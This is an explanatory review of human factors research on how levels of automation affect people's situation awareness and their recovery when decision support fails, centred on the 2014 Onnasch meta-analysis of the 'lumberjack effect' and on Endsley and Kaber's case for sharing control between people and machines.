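# Levels of automation and human performance when decision support fails

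## What levels of automation, situation awareness and failure mean

Decision support is a system that gathers or interprets information, recommends an action or carries one out for a person who remains responsible for the result. Examples include an autopilot, a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm and a program that suggests a diagnosis. People usually do better with such systems while the systems work. Since at least the 1970s, researchers in human factors, the discipline that studies how people work with machines, have asked whether someone who has handed over part of a task still understands the situation, and how well that person copes when the machine stops or goes wrong. The researchers disagree, above all on whether the amount of automation predicts how well people understand and cope.

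*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, cites the common definition of automation as a machine's execution of a function that a human used to carry out. The Commission's definition no longer specifies that a human once carried out the function, because control systems now include functions that designers never expected an operator to perform. Operators have no manual skill to fall back on if nobody has ever performed the function by hand.

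People remain in these systems partly because designers cannot foresee every event and someone has to act when the automation fails. Yet designers often give little thought to what that person will do. At worst, O'Hara and Higgins write, they automate whatever is feasible and affordable and leave the rest to the operators by default.

### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic account of the work that automation leaves to people. She argued that a designer who regards operators as unreliable tries to remove them, but still leaves them every task the designer could not work out how to automate. In a process plant, operators are left to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation prepares them badly for both tasks.

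Taking over manual control requires practised skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output oscillate around the target. Physical skill fades with disuse, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now control the process like an inexperienced one. When that operator takes over, something is probably wrong with the plant and the job demands more skill than usual.

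Taking over from automation also requires an understanding of what the plant is doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to step in quickly does not have that time and must decide with very little information.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier, because experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the human watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. A control system may also "camouflage" a fault, in Bainbridge's word, by correcting for its effects until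 it no longer can. To prevent this, she recommended that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

Bainbridge's five-page paper reports no experiment and argues from industrial practice and other people's studies. Many of the people monitoring the plants it describes had once run the process manually, and Bainbridge worried that later generations would lack the skills the plants still relied on. To test the argument, researchers need a way to specify how much of a task a machine has taken over.

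### Levels and stages

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles that carry sensors and mechanical arms. Many seabed jobs differ every time, so a fixed automatic routine cannot do them, but an arm steered remotely by a person is slower and clumsier than a diver's hands. It therefore made sense to divide the work between person and computer, which can be done in many ways.

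Sheridan and Verplank's scale is built from a few steps, as Kaber and Endsley explain in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. The human or the computer gets the options, selects one, approves it, starts the action and tells the other what happened. Sheridan and Verplank divided these steps between the two in different combinations to produce ten levels. The scale is best known in the condensed form that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which is roughly as follows.

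| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
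| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Selects and acts without reference to the person |

The steps between levels differ in kind. From level 2 to level 4, the computer offers the person fewer options. If the person does not respond, the computer holds off at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, the computer does the same work and only its reporting changes. The same number can also mean something different on another scale. At level 5 of Endsley and Kaber's ten-level scale, the person and the computer both come up with options, the person chooses, and the computer carries out the choice. At level 5 in the table, the computer chooses and the person only consents.

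Almost everything in the table concerns choosing and carrying out actions, but a machine can also take over the work that comes before a choice. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. The level of automation describes how much of a given stage the machine does, from none of it to all of it without human input.

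If a monitor picks out a hospital patient's falling blood pressure and rising temperature and sounds an alert, it automates part of information acquisition. Software that combines these readings with laboratory results and proposes a diagnosis, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), automates analysis. The same software may also recommend a drug and a dose, which is action selection. An automatic infusion pump that delivers the drug handles implementation.

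Each of these can be more or less automatic. The monitor might highlight the abnormal readings or hide the normal ones. The treatment advice might be a list of three drugs, a single drug, or an order that goes through unless the doctor cancels it within a minute. The stages are partly independent. A hospital can fully automate diagnosis and leave treatment entirely to the doctor, or it can let the doctor's own diagnosis trigger an automatic choice of treatment.

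Parasuraman and colleagues offered the model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. They argued that this choice matters because automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them. In the hospital example, a doctor who receives a finished diagnosis no longer has to make one but has to judge whether to believe it, which is a different task and may require different information.

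### Degree of automation

To test whether more automation does more harm, researchers first need a way to tell which of two systems is more automated. They use the degree of automation, a rank order that combines stage and level. A system ranks above another if it has a higher level at the same stage, a later stage at the same level, or both a higher level and a later stage. Work done entirely by hand ranks lowest, at zero.

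In the hospital, an order that goes through unless the doctor cancels it is more automated than a list of three drugs to choose from. Both automate action selection, but the order leaves the doctor less to do. A system that provides an alert, a diagnosis and a recommended treatment is more automated than one that provides only the alert and diagnosis, because it adds a later stage and automates the earlier ones just as much.

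The rules cannot rank two systems when one has a higher level of automation and the other automates a later stage. Suppose one program makes a diagnosis by itself, displays only the conclusion and leaves the treatment to the doctor. This is a high level of automation at an early stage. Another program leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, then lists every treatment that would fit it, which is a low level at a late stage. Ranking them would require knowing how many steps of level in analysis are equivalent to one step in action selection, but a rank order does not show how far apart systems are.

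For the same reason, ranks are meaningful only among systems compared directly in the same experiment. The third-ranked system in an aviation study is not necessarily more automated than the second-ranked system in a study of process control. Researchers who pool experiments from different fields therefore first check whether performance rises or falls with rank within each experiment, then combine the results.

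"Later means more" is a convention that researchers agree on before they collect any data. It seems natural because designers who automate the choice of an action have usually automated the earlier stages too. Experiments are needed to show whether people find it harder to recover when later-stage automation fails.

### Situation awareness and how to test it

Bainbridge's operator without a picture of the plant lacks what researchers now call situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley defined it as perceiving what matters in the situation, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. A nurse may see that the blood pressure has dropped (perception), realise that together with the fever it points to an infection (understanding), and expect it to keep dropping unless somebody treats the patient (anticipation). A person can have the earlier parts without the later ones, as when a nurse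 reads the number correctly without realising what it means.

Researchers count loss of situation awareness among the problems of being "out of the loop". Kaber and Endsley apply the phrase to anyone who supervises a computer, monitors it, or accepts and rejects its actions, because that person no longer controls the process directly. They associate this role with missed changes, misplaced trust, lost awareness and decaying manual skill. This report uses the phrase more narrowly, for an operator who no longer follows the task closely enough to take it over well. That definition leaves open whether a supervisor is out of the loop, which the experiments are meant to test.

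The usual test of situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). An operator performs the task in a simulator. At a moment the operator cannot predict, the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks a batch of questions about the situation. The experimenter then marks each answer right or wrong against the simulator's record, usually with some tolerance. For example, a pilot's estimate of ground speed might pass if it is within ten miles per hour. Asking people how aware they are instead does not work well, since they cannot report what they failed to notice.

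The questions cover all three parts of the definition. In a version for nuclear control rooms, experimenters ask whether the water level has risen, fallen or stayed the same in the pressuriser, the vessel that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. They also ask what the level will do over the next few minutes. They draw the questions at random from a long list, because operators who knew what was coming would watch those instruments and neglect others. Any apparent gain in awareness might then be only a shift of attention.

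To test whether the freeze itself disturbs the work, Endsley had six former military pilots fly ninety simulated combat missions. They expected no interruption in some missions and knew one might come in others, half of which were interrupted. Neither kills nor losses differed significantly between the conditions. That is reassuring, but a study of six pilots could easily have missed a modest effect. The test also captures only what the operator holds in mind while the screens are dark, and a good operator may not remember a value but still know exactly where to find it.

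Some researchers infer lost awareness from late or missing responses instead of asking operators questions. This is easier and doesn't interrupt the task. But it makes the explanation circular, because poor awareness is then used to explain the same missed fault it was inferred from.

Kaber and Endsley measured situation awareness and performance during automation failure separately in a laboratory task. Thirty students had to clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre, with a computer doing varying amounts of the work. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the experimenters froze the display three times and used SAGAT questions to measure what the students knew. In the other two, they switched the automation off three times, for a minute each, to measure how well the students could carry on by hand.

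### Lost support and wrong advice

Automation can fail by shutting off or by giving wrong advice, and the literature often treats these quite different failures as interchangeable. If an infusion pump stops, the nurse can see that it has stopped and must regulate the drug by hand. Return-to-manual performance is how well the nurse does this. If a diagnostic program names the wrong disease, the program is still running and the doctor has no task to take over. The doctor must first notice that the advice is wrong, then set it aside and find the right answer.

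Failure performance is the wider term and covers how well a person copes with either event. Its counterpart is routine performance, which describes how well human and machine do together while the automation works. The distinction between lost support and wrong advice matters because the two make different demands. When support disappears in plain view, the person needs manual skill and a current picture of the situation. When wrong advice arrives looking just like right advice, everything depends first on whether the person checks. An experiment on lost support may therefore say little about how people handle wrong advice, and the reverse is true as well. (Real equipment fails in more ways than these two.)

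The crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit in 1987 had elements of both lost support and wrong advice. The crew began their take-off with the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that add lift at low speed, in the wrong position. Kaber and Endsley recount that the automatic system that should have warned them did not function, and that the crew relied on it and failed to check the setting themselves. All but one of the people on board died. From an engineer's point of view, this was lost support. For the pilots, the system's silence amounted to wrong advice and hid the failure, because a working system would also have been silent if the flaps and slats had been set correctly.

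### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has been reliable. Bainbridge had described it without using the word, writing that operators do not monitor an automatic system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Kaber and Endsley define complacency slightly differently, as excessive trust. Trust is an attitude that experimenters have to ask about or infer, whereas checking is behaviour they can measure by counting how often an operator opens the raw data behind a recommendation.

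The definition of complacency is hard to apply because it depends on what counts as "too little" checking. If a system fails once in ten thousand cases and the operator has other urgent work, checking every case would be a poor use of time, so an operator who misses the one failure has not necessarily been complacent. To show that an operator was complacent, one has to say how much checking would have been right, given the system's reliability, the consequences of a miss and the operator's other tasks.

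Automation bias is an error in the decision a person makes, either following wrong automated advice (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). A doctor who prescribes for the wrong disease because the program named it commits an error of commission. A nurse who overlooks a deteriorating patient because no alert sounded commits an error of omission, as did the crew at Detroit.

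Complacency often leads to automation bias, and many authors discuss them together, but either can occur alone. A nurse who has stopped looking at the patient because the monitor is so dependable may be complacent even when the monitor is right. A doctor who checks the laboratory results, sees that they contradict the program's diagnosis and goes along with the program anyway shows automation bias without complacency.

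## The view that more automation means worse performance when it fails

One view is that the more a machine does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. Its main proponents are the psychologists Christopher Wickens, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey and the human factors engineer Angelia Sebok. They call it the lumberjack effect because the taller a tree is, the farther it falls.

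*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a computer that helps surgeons find their way during an operation (DOA stands for degree of automation). While the computer works, surgeons with a highly automated version should be faster and more accurate, with less effort, than surgeons with a simpler one. If it fails or makes a mistake, their performance should suffer more.

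The claim that people "suffer more" when a more automated system fails can mean two things. It can mean that their performance drops further from its routine level. This is almost bound to happen, because if better automation improves routine performance and everyone does equally badly by hand, the people with better automation lose more when it fails. It can also mean that they perform worse after the failure than people whose automation had been doing less. This second claim is more serious because it means that simpler automation would have left them better off when it failed. Onnasch, Wickens and their colleagues drew this version as a curve in 2014, with failure performance declining as the degree of automation rises.

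Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, set out the argument in five steps. Few people in the field would dispute the first three. Automation helps, which is why people use it. It can fail, through a fault or by doing something its user did not expect. The user may then respond badly, partly from having lost track of the situation. The fourth step is the lumberjack effect, in which a higher degree of automation increases both the help and the harm. The fifth is a proposed remedy, which is that transparency, meaning a display of what the automation is doing and why, can reduce the harm.

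In 2017, Sebok and Wickens gave three reasons why people respond badly when automation fails. Two of them, complacency and fading manual skill, were already in Bainbridge's account. The third is that people understand and remember a situation less well if they have not been acting in it. Psychologists call this the generation effect, after the finding that people remember what they have produced better than what they have only read. Wickens expects people to respond worst the first time a system fails, because they don't expect the failure.

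### How the 2014 meta-analysis worked

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Manzey. Some earlier experiments had shown the trade-off and others had not, while one by Endsley and Kiris in 1995 suggested that a medium level of automation was best. Most were too small to settle the question alone.

Onnasch and colleagues looked for experiments from 1990 onwards that compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure, and found eighteen. Wickens and colleagues later described a stricter rule, under which each experiment also had to measure either failure performance or situation awareness. Five of the eighteen have no value for either measure, so they contribute to the evidence that automation helps but not to the evidence that it harms.

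The analysts first ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, starting at 0 for manual work. One analyst did the ranking and two others checked it. The ranking rules cannot compare a higher level at an early stage with a lower level at a late one, but no experiment required that comparison.

Next, they sorted the measures into six outcomes. Routine performance might mean how quickly people identified a fault in one experiment and how accurately they made decisions in another. Return-to-manual performance was measured in the same ways, but after the automation had failed completely. Two more outcomes concerned a secondary task, which people do alongside the main one and which shows how much capacity they have to spare. The last two were situation awareness and self-rated workload.

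Onnasch and colleagues measured situation awareness partly by asking people about the situation, but they also counted following wrong advice, or overlooking a problem that the automation had not flagged, as a sign of poor awareness. The return-to-manual figure therefore covers only lost support, while some of the evidence on wrong advice is counted under awareness. Inferring awareness from errors in this way is circular, because part of what the analysis reports as lost awareness is itself poor performance when the automation fails.

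They then ranked the conditions again, this time by outcome, and treated two conditions as tied unless the original experiment had found a significant difference between them. A conventional meta-analysis would have averaged effect sizes, but the original papers rarely reported them, and requiring them would have excluded many of the experiments.

For each experiment and each outcome, they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree. The calculation takes every possible pair of conditions. A pair agrees if the more automated condition ranks higher on the outcome and disagrees if it ranks lower. Allowing for ties, the formula is:

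τ = (A − D) / √(P × Q)

Here A is the number of pairs that agree and D is the number that disagree. P is the number of pairs that differ in degree of automation, and Q is the number that differ in outcome. Tau runs from −1, when the rankings are exactly opposed, to +1, when they match.

Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, ranked 1, 2 and 3, and only the highest produces significantly better performance. The two lower degrees tie, so the outcome ranks are 1.5, 1.5 and 3. In two of the three pairs, the higher degree has the better outcome, and no pair shows the reverse. All three pairs differ in degree, but only two differ in outcome, so tau is 2 / √(3 × 2), or 0.816. This value appears four times in the published table of results, twice with a minus sign.

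### What the ranks leave out

Outcome ranks of 1, 2.5 and 2.5 also give a tau of 0.816, but here all the gain comes between the lowest and middle degrees of automation, rather than at the highest degree as in the worked example. If the lowest condition is manual work, these ranks show only that having automation is better than having none, but they would still count as evidence that performance rises with the degree of automation.

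The method also discards the size of every effect. If a high degree of automation delays recovery by one second in one experiment and by a minute in another, both experiments get the same tau, provided both differences are significant. A one-minute delay that just misses significance in a small experiment would count as no difference. Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge that their coding is coarse and think it may have led them to underestimate the trends, which is plausible because ties pull tau towards zero. But the averages also don't show how many seconds, errors or accidents a higher degree of automation adds.

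The analysts combined the experiments by averaging the taus for each outcome and using a t test to check whether the average differed from zero. They gave every experiment the same weight, regardless of how many people took part. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning, critics who work with nuclear control-room simulators, say they have lingering questions about whether this ranking method can support conclusions about the effects of automation, but they do not specify the questions.

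### What the analysis found

The table gives the average tau for each outcome except secondary-task performance after a breakdown. Only three experiments measured that outcome, and none found that it varied with the degree of automation. The one-tailed p values are calculated from the published t statistics. They differ from the published p values only for workload and, very slightly, for situation awareness. The two-tailed values are twice as large.

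| Outcome | Experiments | Mean tau | Negative / near zero / positive | One-tailed p | Two-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | 1 / 3 / 12 | .0005 | .001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | 5 / 3 / 1 | .03 | .06 |
| Routine secondary-task performance | 8 | +.29 | 0 / 5 / 3 | .04 | .08 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | 6 / 4 / 2 | .11 | .23 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 5 / 4 / 2 | .05 | .10 |

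More automation usually improved routine performance, as designers intend. Performance was better in twelve of the sixteen experiments and worse in only one.

The evidence on return-to-manual performance is thinner and more mixed. Five of the nine taus are negative, ranging from −.33 to −1. Two are zero, and another is effectively zero at +.025. The ninth is +.33, from an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which people who had used more automation recovered somewhat better. Onnasch and colleagues mention the five negative and three null results in their text, but not the positive one.

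They place more weight on a comparison within experiments. They report that in eight of the nine, more automation had a more favourable relation to routine performance than to return-to-manual performance. However, their table gives values for both outcomes in only eight experiments, and seven of those fit. That is still a strikingly regular pattern, but it mostly supports the weaker reading of the lumberjack effect, that people with more automation drop further from their routine performance. In three of the seven, return-to-manual performance did not decline as the degree of automation increased.

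Results for situation awareness are similarly mixed. Five experiments found less of it with more automation, four found no relation, and two, both by Endsley and Kaber, found more. Automation could reduce situation awareness by leaving a person less to do in the task, or increase it by leaving them more time to look around.

Secondhand accounts often oversimplify the findings. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, a review of adaptive systems, describes the analysis as covering 14 studies and showing that the level of automation had "an overall negative impact on performance". The analysis actually covered 18 studies, and performance improved as long as the automation worked. Sebok and Wickens wrote in 2017 that all the experiments had recorded performance both in normal operation and during failures. However, only half of the experiments have a value for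 return-to-manual performance.

### Checking the statistics

The t test compares the average tau with the scatter among experiments. For return-to-manual performance, the nine taus average −.337, with a standard deviation of about .465. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of nine gives a standard error of .155. The average is therefore 2.18 standard errors below zero, which is the t statistic in the published table.

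Onnasch and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction as evidence against chance. The one-tailed p value for return-to-manual performance is .031. A two-tailed test, which counts results in either direction, gives about .06 for return-to-manual performance and about .10 for situation awareness.

A one-tailed test is defensible if theory predicts the direction of the effect and the opposite result would not matter. The first condition holds here, because the idea that automation leaves people unprepared was decades old. The second fails, because designers would want to know if more automation improved people's awareness or recovery, as a few of the experiments found. With two-tailed tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the gain in routine performance is well established, while the evidence that awareness and recovery get worse is suggestive.

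The p value printed for workload appears to be wrong. The table gives a t statistic of −1.284 and a critical value of −1.363, so the result falls short of the analysts' own threshold. The printed p value is .056, but the correct one-tailed value is about .11, which suggests that the one-tailed value was mistakenly halved. The table's critical values are also more lenient than usual, since they correspond to a one-tailed threshold of 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, a pool of twelve experiments would need a t of about −1.80. Half of the experiments found lower workload with more automation, but the pooled result does not establish that effect.

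For situation awareness, the t statistic of −1.809 is almost exactly at the 5 per cent threshold of −1.812 for a one-tailed test with eleven experiments. The table gives p as .049 and the text gives it as .04, but it works out at .050. The difference is too small to matter in substance, but it shows that a slight change in the data could have moved the result to either side of the threshold.

The last discrepancy is harmless. Onnasch and colleagues give the average tau for routine performance on secondary tasks as +.03 in their text but .291 in their table. Only the figure in the table fits the individual results and the t statistic, so the one in the text must be a misprint.

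A more serious problem is that the test treats the nine return-to-manual experiments as independent, though they come from only a few research groups. Endsley and Kaber, together or with others, account for four, and Lorenz and colleagues for two. Two more come from Manzey's group in Berlin, to which Onnasch also belonged. The Berlin experiments gave taus of −.82 and −1, among the three most negative. The average of the other seven is about −.17, which is not significant even with a one-tailed test. The Berlin experiments may well be better than the others, so this is no reason to discard their results. But in 2014 the evidence that more automation harms recovery came from so few studies that a different set could have changed the conclusion.

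Onnasch and colleagues wrote that they had "fairly conclusively" confirmed the lumberjack hypothesis. That wording is fair for the benefits of automation but too strong for its costs. They were more careful about situation awareness, asking readers to treat the link with caution because of low statistical power. In the NASA talk, Wickens called the loss of awareness significant but weak, and added that its correlation with the degree of automation does not prove causation.

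### Who took part and what might change the result

The participants were students in fourteen of the eighteen experiments, Air Force personnel new to the task in one, and experts in three. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise affected the trade-off, but three experiments with experts could hardly have revealed a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning later failed to find the trade-off among licensed operators in a nuclear simulator. In their 2020 reply, Wickens and colleagues conceded that the lack of real operators in complex settings was an "obvious drawback" and called it an open question whether the trade-off holds there.

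In *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, Pak (2026) argues that all the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes from people trained for a task within a well-defined field, and that it is unknown whether the effect extends to the general public using generative AI. Many of the participants studied were students, but this is compatible with Pak's claim because experimenters normally train students on the simulated task first.

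Onnasch and colleagues also looked for factors that might strengthen or weaken the trade-off. Neither the number of tasks people had to do at once nor the design of the display seemed to make a difference, though they did not conclude that good displays don't help, because that comparison had too little statistical power. They could not test the effect of letting people experience a failure during training, because none of the experiments had done this. The trade-off was much steeper when the automation went beyond analysing the situation to recommending or taking action, and this was the only factor that stood out.

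### Whether any degree of automation is free of cost

Onnasch and colleagues concluded that their results cast doubt on any simple rule that a medium level of automation is best. The reasoning behind such a rule is that people who keep some part in the task might get much of the benefit of automation and still be able to take over when it fails. The researchers argued that each step up in automation seems to bring a greater risk of poor recovery, so even low levels don't provide benefits without added risk.

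Whether this is right depends on how performance during failures changes as the degree of automation increases. It might decline steadily, or it might stay flat at first and then fall steeply, in which case the sensible choice would be the highest degree before the drop. Onnasch and colleagues drew a hypothetical curve of the second kind to explain why the shape matters, and marked the best point on it.

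The analysts' method uses ranks, so it cannot show where performance declines or by how much. Suppose people recover equally well from failures at the lower two of three degrees of automation and worse at the highest. The outcome ranks are 2.5, 2.5 and 1, and tau is −.816. If recovery instead worsens only between the lowest and middle degrees, the ranks are 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and tau is again −.816. A steady decline with three significant differences gives −1, but so could a tiny decline followed by a huge one. The analysts say that their data cannot show whether the trade-off is linear. By the same reasoning, the data cannot show that performance worsens at every step.

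The analysis does undermine the claim that a medium degree of automation is best in general. If recovery usually peaked in the middle, it would rise with the first steps of automation and fall with the later ones, and the taus would tend to cluster around zero, but their average is below zero. Some systems may still have a medium degree of automation that worsens recovery little or not at all, and one of Wickens's own experiments seems to have found such a case.

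### The robotic arm

Li, Wickens, Sarter and Sebok ran this experiment with a simulated robotic arm like those astronauts use on the space station. The operator steers the arm past obstacles to a target while watching it through several cameras, and has to combine the views mentally. This is hard enough that astronauts train for hundreds of hours. Thirty-six people did a simplified version after several hours of practice.

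In one of three conditions, people steered the arm entirely by hand. In another, they steered with an orange line on the screen showing the recommended path. In the third, an autopilot followed the line. Everything worked for six trials. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the orange line led into a table and the autopilot followed it. People steering entirely by hand also received the wrong coordinates. The alarm that should have warned of an obstacle failed on that trial too.

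While the automation worked, the orange line improved speed and accuracy over manual control, and the autopilot improved them further. When the path was wrong, the arm hit the table or entered a forbidden zone most often for people using the autopilot. Wickens concluded that the results fit the lumberjack effect, but also that the orange line had brought benefits over manual control "with minimal 'failure' cost". Performance when the automation failed was therefore much closer to staying flat and then dropping than to falling with each increase in automation.

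The meta-analysis already included this experiment, as a paper in preparation, so the experiment does not independently confirm it. In the meta-analysis, the experiment had the most extreme values possible for three outcomes, with +1 for routine performance and −1 for both workload and situation awareness. It contributed nothing to the average for return-to-manual performance, presumably because the automation kept working with bad data instead of stopping. It is still an unusually direct test of wrong guidance, because it varied the degree of automation and let people get used to a working system before a single unexpected failure.

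### From a finding to a model

If the lumberjack effect is a regularity, designers should be able to use it to predict how people will cope with a system before it is built. Sebok and Wickens (2017) described three software tools for making such predictions. All three include a model of how likely a person is to notice a change on a display. The person is more likely to notice the change if it is conspicuous, and less likely if they do not expect it, are busy or are looking elsewhere.

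One of the tools simulates operators of the robotic arm. It predicts that when the autopilot is flying, they will look less at the displays that would reveal an error, because the arm moves more smoothly and they expect fewer failures. Looking less leads to a worse response to a failure. Across the three conditions of the experiment, the predictions correlated .97 with how people responded to the failure. But with only three pairs of numbers, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would arise by chance about one time in six.

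Another tool predicts how astronauts on long missions will cope when automation fails while they are doing something else. It takes into account the degree of automation, the system's reliability, how noticeable the failure is, and whether the system gives wrong advice or none. To test it, experimenters had people operate the robotic arm while monitoring a simulated system that controlled a spacecraft cabin's air. A decision aid diagnosed faults in the air system and gave repair instructions until the end of the experiment, when it unexpectedly gave no help.

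The tool's predictions correlated .99 with the time people took to detect a fault and .88 with the total time they took to repair it. There were four conditions this time, with the aid either present or missing and the arm either more or less automated. The test shows that the tool can predict how much people slow down when the aid is missing and how this varies with their other work. But the aid that failed always had the same degree of automation, so the test does not show the lumberjack effect, in which people slow down more when the missing aid had been doing more for them.

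The remaining tool evaluates flight management systems, the computers that help airline pilots plan and fly a route. It checks for problems such as mode changes that a pilot could easily miss. Five raters, most with experience as pilots, used it on three designs and ranked them in the order that Sebok and Wickens had expected. This supports using the tool to find confusing displays, but nobody in the test had to deal with a failure. Of the three validations, only the one with the robotic arm is directly relevant to the lumberjack effect, and it uses the same experiment that already supported the effect.

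### Later tests

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) have since tested part of the pattern in a larger experiment, reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. In a simulated air traffic control task, 204 students accepted aircraft into their sector, handed them on to the next, and had to stop any two from coming too close. For half of the students, the automation highlighted all pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students decided which pairs were in danger and intervened. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one of the aircraft 1,000 feet higher.

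Over 90 minutes, the automation handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed six. It did not signal the misses, and the screen still showed it as active. The students' task after a miss was closer to catching an omission than to taking over from a machine that had visibly stopped, although Griffiths and colleagues call it a return to manual control.

The students with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average than the other group to resolve the conflicts the automation missed. This difference is .46 of a standard deviation, usually considered a small to medium effect, and is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the two groups resolved about as many of these conflicts, with no significant difference between them. How much the delay matters depends on how far apart the aircraft still were.

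This adds an estimate of the size of the effect from a large sample, which the 2014 analysis could not provide. However, the students with less automation resolved every conflict themselves throughout the experiment, so for them a missed conflict differed from an ordinary one only in the absence of highlighting. They had also had far more recent practice. The result therefore fits the generation effect and simple practice equally well.

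The experiment also tested only half of the trade-off. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness or how well the students detected conflicts while the automation worked, to avoid lengthening and interrupting the task. Workload was slightly lower with more automation, but the difference was not significant. The students with less automation raised more false alarms, intervening between aircraft that would have passed each other safely, which suggests that the simpler system also had a drawback.

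The meta-analysis *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combines 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and finds that people with better situation awareness tend to perform moderately better. The lumberjack model depends on this link because it attributes poor recovery to lost awareness. But the model also requires that more automation reduces awareness, and the general link between awareness and performance is not evidence of that.

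*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled experiments on adaptive automation, in which the system shifts work between person and machine as circumstances change. Adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved task performance, which is encouraging for designers who want to avoid a fixed choice between high and low automation. However, the analysis did not repeat the 2014 comparison of how people cope after working with different fixed degrees of automation.

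## The view that people should keep part of the control

Mica Endsley, David Kaber and their colleagues proposed a more hopeful answer to the same problem. If people cope badly with a failure because they have stopped doing the task, designers can have them keep doing part of it.

An intermediate level of automation, where a person and a computer share the work, could be worthwhile even if people usually recover less well from failures as automation increases. Endsley and her colleagues have to show that some ways of dividing the work keep much of automation's benefit with little loss in recovery, and that this happens because the person stays active in the task.

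### Why taking part should help

In 1997, Kaber and Endsley described the roles that remain for people once designers have automated everything a computer can do. A monitor scans displays for problems. A supervisor may also choose plans and take back control from moment to moment. A passive information processor watches what another controller does, tries to understand it, and accepts or rejects it. They argued that people are bad at all of these roles because, during normal operation, they do little of the planning, deciding and acting that would keep their understanding of the process up to date. A supervisor may also have too little to do, while a monitor may have too many instruments to watch.

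Supporters of this view cite a Boeing 747 that nearly crashed into the Pacific. The autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so the pilot did not know about the problem until the autopilot reached its limits. The jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

Kaber and Endsley proposed that designers assign each function of a task to the person, the computer or both, based on what each does well after a failure as well as in normal operation. They expected this to keep people alert and practiced. They also expected it to prevent some failures, because a person who still makes decisions can avoid the computer's bad ones.

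### The navigation experiment

This view first rested on an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995). People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, set to one of five levels of control. At the lowest level people decided alone, and at the highest the program decided and acted alone. At the three levels in between, the program suggested an option, acted on its choice if the person agreed, or acted unless the person vetoed it. Then the expert system failed, and people had to decide without it.

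Lower situation awareness went with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris also found that how much awareness people lost depended heavily on the level of control. The loss was in their understanding. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) cites the experiment to support the claim that someone who only monitors can know the basic facts and still have a poor grasp of what is changing.

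Endsley and Kiris had several possible explanations for poor takeovers. People might stop paying attention, trust the program too much, or get different feedback from the system once it was automated. They might also take in information passively, seeing it without having to work with it. Endsley and Kiris judged passive processing the most likely cause of the lost awareness, and the pattern in the answers makes this plausible, because people who had neglected the display should have known less about what was on it. Somebody watching a program choose a route can read the facts without relating each one to the destination, as they would have to if they were choosing the route themselves.

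The inference counts against the idea that people looked away. It counts less against overtrust, because a person who trusts the program may keep looking at the screen without thinking about it. Questions about basic facts may also be easier than questions about their meaning, in which case a modest loss of attention would affect only answers to the harder ones. Self-rated workload had no overall relation to the level of automation in this experiment, so people with more automation did not report working less, which mildly supports Endsley and Kiris.

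Hancock (2014), in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*, found a related effect in twelve professional pilots flying a simulator. The pilots always steered and monitored instruments themselves, but the computer could take over some or all of the targeting. With full automation, it found and identified the target and released the weapon. The pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when the computer did only part of the targeting than when it did all of it, even though full automation left them more time to watch the instruments. The experiment did not test how they coped with a failure, but it suggests that doing part of a task can keep people alert to the rest of their work.

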